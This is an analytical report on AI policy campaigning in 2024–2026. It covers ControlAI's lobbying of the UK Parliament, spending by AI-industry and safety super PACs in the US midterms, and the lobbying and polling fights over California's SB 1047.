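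Technology companies support groups that argue for lighter rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its supporters, and its staff have urged governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Meta provided much of the early funding for the American Edge Project, which argued that regulating American technology companies would help China. Google lists the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, among the groups it supports. In May 2024 Adam Thierer, a fellow there, proposed a "learning period" in which governments would hold off on regulating AI. A year later Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws.

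Thierer had already been arguing for light regulation of new technology for more than a decade. Funding probably affected how many people at R Street and RAND worked on a position, and how soon they had a finished proposal ready when legislators wanted one.

The Center for AI Policy drafted a bill to create a licensing system with independent auditors and emergency powers, as well as smaller bills on whistleblowers and cybersecurity. Congress did not pass the licensing bill, but in three cases congressional offices accepted the center's edits to their own draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power.

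Green-Lowe blamed the centre's closure mainly on funders, who paid for about three researchers for every advocate. He argued that good ideas do not reach Congress on their own. A former colleague who had shared this view later gave more weight to the centre's own mistakes. The centre had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise, and lost two founding members over disagreements about direction. Funders also had reason to be cautious, because clumsy advocacy can make an issue partisan or help write a bad rule into law.

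### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, the non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has had more visible success with the same method. The most detailed account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft.

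ControlAI began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. About three staff wrote to parliamentarians, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a statement and then speak publicly. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of the signatories, 93 were at Westminster, split almost evenly between MPs and peers, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

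Just under half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so many of the 125 must have signed some other way, for example by email. Public pressure contributed little. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or at most one per thousand emails.

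The wording of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* made it easy to sign. Its first sentence says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority, which a sceptic could accept as a fact about what other people have said. The statement then makes a firmer claim, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs could sign without contradicting their party.

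lgonza calls the campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics. Counting only Westminster, where the comparisons are fairest, the record is good but not exceptional:

| Campaign | Length | Supporters at Westminster | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | 93 MPs and peers | About 70 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | About 5½ years | 246 MPs and peers | About 45 |
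| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | About 12 months | 87 MPs | About 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 3½ years | 412 MPs | About 118 |

The two faster campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. Most of the public already wanted a referendum on the EU, and Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff and 200,000 letter-writers behind the Big Ask. ControlAI's achievement was recruiting so many people to a subject that almost no legislator had discussed.

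The briefings also led to action in Parliament. Members of the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties backed it.

In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, using a procedure that gives backbench MPs a short speech and rarely produces a law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A ban is a much stronger demand than keeping a manifesto promise, so ControlAI had won more than token support. The case for the ban relied more on sovereignty than on extinction.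 A speech quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and urged colleagues to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU.

### Companies' meetings with ministers

AI companies had much better access to the ministers who decide policy. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with companies and other supporters of AI in the government's published records between late 2024 and the end of 2025. The science department held 314 of them, or about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry voices combined had 28. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments.

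ControlAI's allies compiled the total, and their figures are not quite consistent. They put the ratio of industry to non-industry voices at the science department at 8.7 to 1, but 314 to 28 is about 11 to 1, so they probably sorted the meetings differently for different counts. Meeting records also give little detail about what was discussed. A minister may have met Google about a data centre or a training scheme rather than regulation. The records also leave out informal contact and meetings with special advisers and backbench MPs, so the true number of contacts is higher. The imbalance is too large to be explained by any of these problems, though it measures access, not results.

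### Whether the briefings changed the government's position

The UK government was already promising a law on the most powerful AI models when ControlAI began its campaign, but it had not introduced one by December 2025. That month, TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) and other articles reported that more than 100 parliamentarians wanted binding controls. The science department replied that "AI is already regulated in the UK", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. In September 2026 the government also rejected Sobel's bill.

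On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The September letter had asked him to use the presidency for an international agreement, so on that point he did what ControlAI's supporters wanted.

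But Burnham credited the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, and recent conversations with the heads of AI laboratories. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Two days before the hearing, Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The work and pensions ministry had suffered a cyberattack the week before, probably carried out with AI tools.

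The announcement included no ban on superintelligence or law on powerful models. The government promised to amend the cybersecurity bill that Sobel had tried to change, but only to review whether the bill should cover government services. ControlAI says it has briefed the Prime Minister's office, and 70 sympathetic parliamentarians may have made Burnham more confident that a warning would be welcome, but there is no direct evidence that they did. The institute's advice and the cyberattack are enough to explain what he said. Company leaders may have influenced him more than ControlAI did, although in this case they were arguing for caution.

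### Does influence work better when few voters are watching?

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper, who studied rules on company takeovers, argued in 2011 that business usually wins "quiet politics", the issues voters pay little attention to. On these issues, politicians gain nothing by opposing companies and depend on them for expertise. AI seems to fit, since voters pay it little attention.

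Campaigners often support the claim with a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 proposed changes in US policy from 1981 to 2002. Once they accounted for the wishes of affluent people and organised interest groups, a proposal had about a 30% chance of becoming policy whether few or many average citizens wanted it. That chance rose from about 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%.

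Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans had agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, which makes it hard to tell whose preferences influenced policy. On the 185 proposals where they disagreed, affluent Americans got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. The study's model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

Gilens and Page's findings are also hard to apply to AI because they did not compare issues that get little attention with prominent ones. They could use only questions that pollsters had thought worth asking, which leaves out the most obscure policies. A 2009 study of gay rights laws in American states provides better evidence, finding that policy followed public opinion more closely on issues that got more news coverage.

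Company influence on the EU's AI Act weakened once it became public. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI company that opposed strict rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for such models with codes of conduct. The proposal caused an outcry in the European Parliament and the press. The final deal in December kept binding duties, with extra ones for the most powerful models, but exempted freely downloadable models, such as those Mistral published, from some of the paperwork. France also had its own reasons to protect a leading domestic company, so Mistral's influence doesn't fully explain the government's position.

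The proposal for a ten-year halt to state AI laws similarly moved from think-tank papers into a congressional bill with little public notice. After a loud public fight, the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

Quiet influence also seems better at stopping laws than at passing them. Political scientists who followed 98 lobbying issues in Washington found that the better-funded side had only a slight advantage, and that on most issues nothing changed for years. Delay helps British AI companies that are content without a new law, and ControlAI's signatures have not yet overcome it. In the United States, delay has hurt the acceleration campaigns, because the pre-emption they want requires an act of Congress.

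## Super PAC spending in the 2026 US elections

Starting in August 2025, the backers of acceleration campaigns tried to get pre-emption through Congress by electing members who would vote for it and frightening those who might not. They borrowed the method from the cryptocurrency industry, which had used it in 2024 and claimed great success. Safety campaigners responded with their own super PACs.

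### The method borrowed from cryptocurrency

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, first raised far more money than single-issue groups usually have, and candidates could see the size of the fund in its public filings. In 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million to unseat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. It also spent smaller sums on friendly candidates in both parties.

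Porter and Brown both lost, and the industry made sure other politicians noticed. Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he [Brown] will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, in the newsletter Citation Needed). White's election-night tally, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, quotes Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasting that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

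Threatening to spend heavily in any race costs much less than doing so in all of them. If a group divided $100 million equally among all 435 House districts, each would get about $230,000, too little to matter in most. But if the group might put $10 million into any one district, all 435 members have to consider the chance that it will choose theirs, so even unspent money adds to the threat.

The method depends on politicians believing that the money caused the defeats, and the evidence for this from 2024 was weaker than the crypto groups claimed. Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points that year, so Brown might have lost anyway. Fairshake also claimed a 91% win rate, but White points out that the crypto groups mostly backed candidates who were going to win. Stand With Crypto, the Coinbase-linked advocacy group, endorsed 39 candidates, 32 of whom had at least a 75% chance of winning.

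Leading the Future copied each part of the method. In Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said the message to politicians was that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. Public First instead promised to support politicians who led such a push.

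### The New York primary

Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had co-written the state's RAISE Act and was running for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is heavily Democratic, so the winner of the June primary was almost certain to win the seat. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's online appeal, quotes his campaign as saying that the super PAC pledged $10 million to defeat him and that its founders said publicly they wanted to "make an example" of him.

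Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that by 19 February 2026 the network had spent $1.1 million on television adverts and messages attacking Bores. Public First's Democratic arm then entered the race with $450,000 in his support.

His campaign complained that the attacks accused him of secretly working for the AI industry and criticised his former job at Palantir, although a Palantir co-founder was among the network's donors. The attacks did not argue that his AI law was too strict. This approach was dishonest if the campaign described it fairly, but it made tactical sense because most Democrats in Manhattan would have seen his support for regulating AI as a point in his favour.

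In March both networks gave polls to Transformer, which reported them in *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Only Public First's poll showed Bores ahead of his rivals, but both Public First and Leading the Future said their adverts were making a difference. The two groups had spent $2.55 million between them by then. Most of the money on Bores's side came later. According to Transformer's spending tracker, safety groups had spent only $3.56 million nationwide by about 10 April.

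Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, led him by 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a halt to new data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

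Published totals for the AI money in this race differ by up to $8 million. The lowest is in *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*, a report on the result in the local newspaper West Side Spirit.

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Side Spirit | $8m | About $11m | About $19m | The two networks |
| Sledge | | | $21.3m | The two networks |
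| Stan | Over $8.1m | About $15m | About $23m | The two networks |
| Rogelberg | $8m | $19m | $27m | Leading the Future and all pro-safety super PACs |

The sources agree that about $8 million was spent against Bores but differ on how much was spent for him. Subtracting $8.1 million from Sledge's total, which is based on election filings, leaves $13.2 million for Public First. This falls between the two other estimates for that network. The local paper's figure is lower, probably because it was published before the last reports arrived, while Stan's rounder, higher figure may include spending that Sledge left out. Rogelberg's $19 million also counts other safety groups, which would have supplied about $6 million. The best estimate is therefore that Public First spent about $13 million and other safety groups $6 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

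About 90,000 people voted in the district's 2022 primary. At a similar turnout, the AI groups' spending would come to about $300 per vote.

The safety side lost the race even though it outspent its opponents by more than two to one. The result doesn't show that the attack adverts beat Bores, because Lasher had Nadler's support and $10 million from a super PAC funded by former mayor Michael Bloomberg, for whom he had once worked. Rogelberg described Lasher as the expected winner.

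A four-point gap would close if two voters in a hundred switched from Lasher to Bores. The adverts that Hewitt and colleagues studied had average effects of up to about that size, so the attacks could have decided the result. But voters also saw more than twice as much advertising on Bores's side, which the attacks would have had to outweigh.

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. The victory did little to advance the group's goal of light regulation, because the winner supported the same AI law as the loser. However, the loser would have known more about AI than most members of Congress.

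In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash to its attacks had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks did make Bores nationally known. But he was also campaigning, and friendly groups were spending $19 million on him, so nobody can say how much of his rise came from the backlash.

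Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate, and took this as a sign that the network knew it wasn't responsible. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". The network may also have held back to avoid reminding voters of who had paid for the adverts.

### Adverts that leave out AI

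For the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns that the two networks ran for and against candidates, and found that the adverts often did not mention AI. Many were about Trump instead, and each network supported or opposed him depending on the audience. Leading the Future's affiliates promoted a "MAGA warrior" in Texas and a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA". Public First's affiliates did the same in Texas, with adverts for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred.

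The groups were trying to elect friendly politicians, which didn't require changing anyone's view of AI. The best advert was whichever one won the most votes. Crypto's adverts had worked the same way. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* notes that the industry spent tens of millions of dollars on a "pro-crypto Congress" without trying to sell voters on crypto.

AI was also a weak subject for adverts because few people vote on it. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm run by the Democratic strategist David Shor, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th, Rogelberg reported.

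Leading the Future also had reason to avoid mentioning AI because most voters disagreed with its position. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so an advert that made people think about AI might have lost votes for the candidate it supported. Public First held the more popular view but also left AI out of many adverts, which suggests that AI's low importance to voters mattered more than the unpopularity of Leading the Future's position.

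Support from AI super PACs may have hurt the candidates they backed. Guardrails Action, which campaigns against AI money in politics, polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC (Landymore, 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*). The group wanted that answer, and its question described an illegal donation, because super PACs can't give money to candidates. People also tend to tell pollsters that they dislike political money and then vote for their party anyway. Still, names such as Think Big, American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC didn't reveal an AI connection to viewers.

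One group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, did promote AI directly. Its advert in Kansas warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit". The group supported the Republican senator Roger Marshall, who lost his seat, but the AI spending on him came to only $81,000.

Most of the adverts were about subjects other than AI, so they probably did very little to change what the public thinks about it. For the same reason, the winners can't credibly claim that voters endorsed their position on AI. If the spending affected policy, it did so through its effect on politicians.

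### From crowded primaries to safe seats

Leading the Future appeared to do very well in the primaries. It backed Jessica Steinmann and Chris Gober in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina with $500,000 to $750,000 each, and all three came first on the opening night in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Later in the year, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates the group had supported had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois, had lost.

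Irwin, in *What the first AI elections tell us*, attributed part of this record to the groups' choice of candidates. Leading the Future was claiming "sure-fire winners" as its own. Steinmann, for example, already had Trump's endorsement. Public First was choosing candidates it liked in closer races and trying to help them win. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, reported that AI and crypto groups together spent nearly $20 million in Illinois, where several Democratic primaries were competitive, and mostly lost.

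Both networks then cut back sharply. Together they spent $50.7 million on the primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future accounted for $7.4 million of the $8.5 million, so Public First had almost stopped spending. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending, about $3 million out of $59 million, had gone to contested general election races.

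Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centre construction. The timing fits his explanation, but Leading the Future may have planned from the start to spend most of its money in primaries. A single-issue group's money has the most effect there, since voters can't rely on party loyalty and the winner in a safe district usually keeps the seat for years.

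The network spent heavily on only one contested race in November, supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan puts the cost at $4.8 million. White's count on the morning after the vote was nearly $4.1 million, which included money for Graham's primary runoff but may have missed the last filings. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The network's support gave Andrews a line of attack, though Graham might have faced the same attack over data centres without it.

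By White's count, AI super PACs spent $79 million over the whole cycle on races for 68 House and Senate seats. This is more than the total for the two big networks because it includes spending by smaller groups and spending in the last week of the campaign.

Most of the wins came in safe seats. White's fullest breakdown is of Fairshake, which told an industry newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. She found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%). Her count differs from Fairshake's by a race or two. Fairshake also accounted for most of the $64 million that crypto groups spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but Brown won.

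White counted 12 competitive races that drew AI or crypto money and had a result by the next morning. The side the groups backed lost nine of them. The groups spent $74.7 million on losing candidates and $28.3 million on winning ones, but $64 million of the losing total was spent in Ohio, where AI groups had no part in the race. The table shows only the competitive races that drew AI money.

| Seat | AI group and spending | Candidate it favoured | Result |
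|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8m | Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1m | Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
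| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (Democrat) | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | Roger Marshall (Republican) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |
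| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Won |

Party explains nearly all of these results. Both Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Ricketts, the one Republican who won, was running against an independent. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) called the election by some measures the Democrats' best result since Watergate. A group that mainly backed Republicans in close races was going to lose most of them that year, whatever it spent.

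The same caution applies to the safety side's successes. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six of its races. Six races is a small sample, and in a Democratic landslide a group could win them all by backing Democrats.

### Did the money work?

In early October, a month before the general election, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Charles 2026). Altman knew the industry's side well, because OpenAI's president had been one of Leading the Future's largest donors. He also had an interest in saying this, because the donations had angered his staff and OpenAI was trying to distance itself from the group. But he was right about public opinion, since AI was no more popular after a year of spending.

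Public First called the general election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Leading the Future did lose its most expensive race in November. But Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either camp lost, and Public First's largest investment of the cycle, in Bores, had also failed. The Democrats' large majorities make strong AI laws more likely, as Hashim argues, but AI spending didn't produce them. He wrote that, outside certain local races and ballot measures, AI did not seem to decide people's votes.

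An NBC exit poll appears to contradict him. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. But voters could give that answer for more than one issue, and Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that larger shares did so for the cost of living, corruption and the war with Iran. The question also combined AI with data centres, which had become a local grievance over bills and land.

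Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said in July that it was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By that measure, a safe seat counts as much as a marginal one, because the member has a vote either way. Sledge also suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the aim might be to buy a few friends who could stop regulation, which takes fewer people than passing it. This is the best argument for the network's strategy, though a member who was certain to win owes the network very little.

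Politicians can also receive support from both sides. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, the Republican front-runner for governor of Florida. Donalds was also one of the four Republicans whom Public First Action praised that summer for backing AI safeguards. Either at least one of the two networks misjudged him, or his views were acceptable to both. The voting records of the members they supported, once the new Congress meets in January, will be a better test of the networks' success than the number who won.

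The spending may also have influenced politicians in ways that election results don't show. A candidate who fears an attack may never mention AI, and a legislator may quietly drop a bill. There is a little evidence that candidates adapted. According to a summary in Ben's Bites' *How some candidates for the midterms are using social media posts*, the New York Times reported that some had written posts online and added "niche buzzwords" to their campaign sites in the hope of attracting money from the two industries' committees. They did this before any group had spent money on them, though some may already have held those views and only wanted the groups to notice.

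Other politicians weren't deterred. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, won in June, and said he would keep working on AI policy. Lasher defied both networks in his victory speech. Sledge observed that by the autumn, candidates were competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI regulation. However, reporters would have missed any politicians who kept quiet out of fear. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to find abandoned bills and ask legislators why they dropped them, and nobody appears to have done this for AI.

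Lawmakers' fear of the super PACs has probably fallen since November. White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage came from this fear, and that Brown's return gives lawmakers less reason to be afraid. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's super PACs too. Lawmakers may be misreading a national swing as proof that the money is weak, just as they misread the 2024 swing as proof that it was powerful. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores twice.

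## Campaigns for and against AI safety laws

The new Congress has not met yet, but lawmakers have already decided several disputes over AI safety bills. The drafts, amendments, letters and official explanations show what each side asked for and what it got.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models. Its final version covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to modify. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, publish a redacted copy, pay for yearly outside audits and be able to shut down any model under their control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the catastrophes covered included mass casualties from a weapon and cyberattacks costing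 over $500 million.

The Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047 with Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, drew on anonymous sources for his account in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. He writes that Economic Security Project Action wanted a public computing cluster, and that this was combined with the safety rules in one bill through "some kind of deal". The coalition grew to include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, several large unions and the National Organization for Women, according to a sponsors' statement quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. In September, more than 4,000 people phoned the governor's office to ask him to sign the bill.

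Andreessen Horowitz ran the most public campaign against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Its website, stopsb1047.com, offered Californians a form letter and claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Google, Meta and OpenAI also objected to the bill. The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist close to Governor Gavin Newsom and that the start-up investor Y Combinator hired its first lobbyist in the state.

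Opponents also ridiculed the idea of catastrophe. The technology trade group Chamber of Progress said in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* that the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world" and urged lawmakers to address "real-life" harms. The newsletter From the New World quotes Democrats on the House science committee making a similar complaint, that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks". Critics of the AI companies had used this contrast against the pause letter in 2023, but a year later it served the companies.

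Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, criticised it the next day. The American Prospect calculated that three of the eight had together received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies whose industry groups opposed the bill. The total includes donations from the companies' employees. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, so many of the donors were their constituents, and the donations don't show that the three would otherwise have supported the bill.

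Opponents of California's SB 1047 argued that Congress should act instead. But KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, noted that no committee in Congress had approved anything of similar scope.

### The claim that developers could go to jail

Y Combinator organised a letter from start-ups claiming that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this categorically false.

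The claim that developers could be jailed had some basis in the bill. Early versions made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* pointed out that perjury carries up to four years in prison. The group compared the bill to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had used a Mustang. But a person commits perjury in California only by wilfully stating something they know to be false, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* was closer to the text. It warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the regulator could lead to jail, though it didn't mention that the developer would have to be lying.

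In August legislators replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with a civil one. Critics had also said that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety. The bill asked only for "reasonable assurance" and said that this did not mean certainty, but legislators changed the phrase to the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care". Brookings thinks exaggerated claims influenced both changes, so they probably led to real concessions, although the perjury change may not have mattered much because prosecutors rarely bring such cases.

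The concessions didn't satisfy the opponents. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a business coalition, still criticized the bill for "demanding unrealistic guarantees". House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments within days of their release but said substantial problems remained.

### Letters from company leaders and actors

Anthropic influenced the bill's text more than any other company with a public position. In July it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, mainly to stop the state from punishing companies for poor safety practices before any harm had happened. Legislators mostly agreed, and the final version let the attorney general sue only when catastrophic harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings judged that the change greatly weakened the bill.

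In a letter to the governor signed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. Anthropic also blamed the bill's supporters for much of the opposition, saying they had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate AI, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Elon Musk endorsed the bill days before the last votes, even though it would have covered his own AI company.

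In late September 2024, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry signed a letter urging Governor Newsom to sign an AI safety bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024), they told him "We voted for you" and asked him not to stand up for only "a few Silicon Valley giants". The letter was about catastrophic threats, but Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, wrote that some of the actors dismissed such threats and simply disliked AI. If so, the letter was an early example of safety groups recruiting allies who did not share their main fear.

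### Two polls with opposite results

Just before the final votes, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which more voters opposed SB 1047 than supported it. The pollster's memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), does not name a client. Earlier polls by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for government action on catastrophic AI risks, had found support of 59% to 70%, but critics had objected to their wording. AIPI therefore wrote the questions for its next poll with Ball and published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

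| | Poll promoted by the Chamber of Commerce | AIPI's poll with Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | 9–12 August | 13–14 September |
| Likely voters | 1,005 | 1,018 |
| What the bill would do | Make start-ups pay fines "if they don't implement orders from state bureaucrats" | Require "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance" |
| Case against | Companies might leave, "taking investment and jobs away from California" | "centralization of power within the AI industry" |
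| Case for | None | Models might be used for "cyberattacks or aiding in the development of biological weapons" |
| Support | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 46% | 25% |
| Neutral or unsure | 26% | About 13% |

Each poll's margin of error was about three points, so chance can't explain a 34-point gap in support. The wording is a much better explanation than voters changing their minds in the month between the polls, though some may have. The Chamber's question included no argument for the bill. It mentioned start-ups, although the bill covered only models costing more than most start-ups could raise. It also mentioned a new regulatory agency, which legislators replaced with a smaller board days after the interviews ended. Even with this wording, opponents of the bill fell short of a majority.

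AIPI's question was much fairer, although it put the supporters' argument last. Its argument against the bill was about competition and open-source AI, which may worry voters less than losing jobs. In the same poll, supporters led by 37 points on this question, 26 after a longer set of arguments from both sides, and 15 when the question named prominent people on each side. The questions were not identical, but the shrinking lead suggests that many people's support was weak. Most had probably never heard of the bill before the pollster described it.

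Both sides presented their results as public opinion. AIPI openly says that it wants to shape public opinion as well as measure it. Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, added a national survey, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047 and AI* (2024). Most of its respondents lived outside California, where Newsom was governor.

### Newsom's veto

The Senate passed the bill by 30 votes to 9 in its last vote, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a research body. Opponents then needed to persuade only Newsom. He told the Los Angeles Times that a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". He was probably half joking, but if decisions are made that way, a campaign with lobbyists who know the governor has an advantage over one with 4,000 callers. In Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill*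 (2024), he said of California's position in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that".

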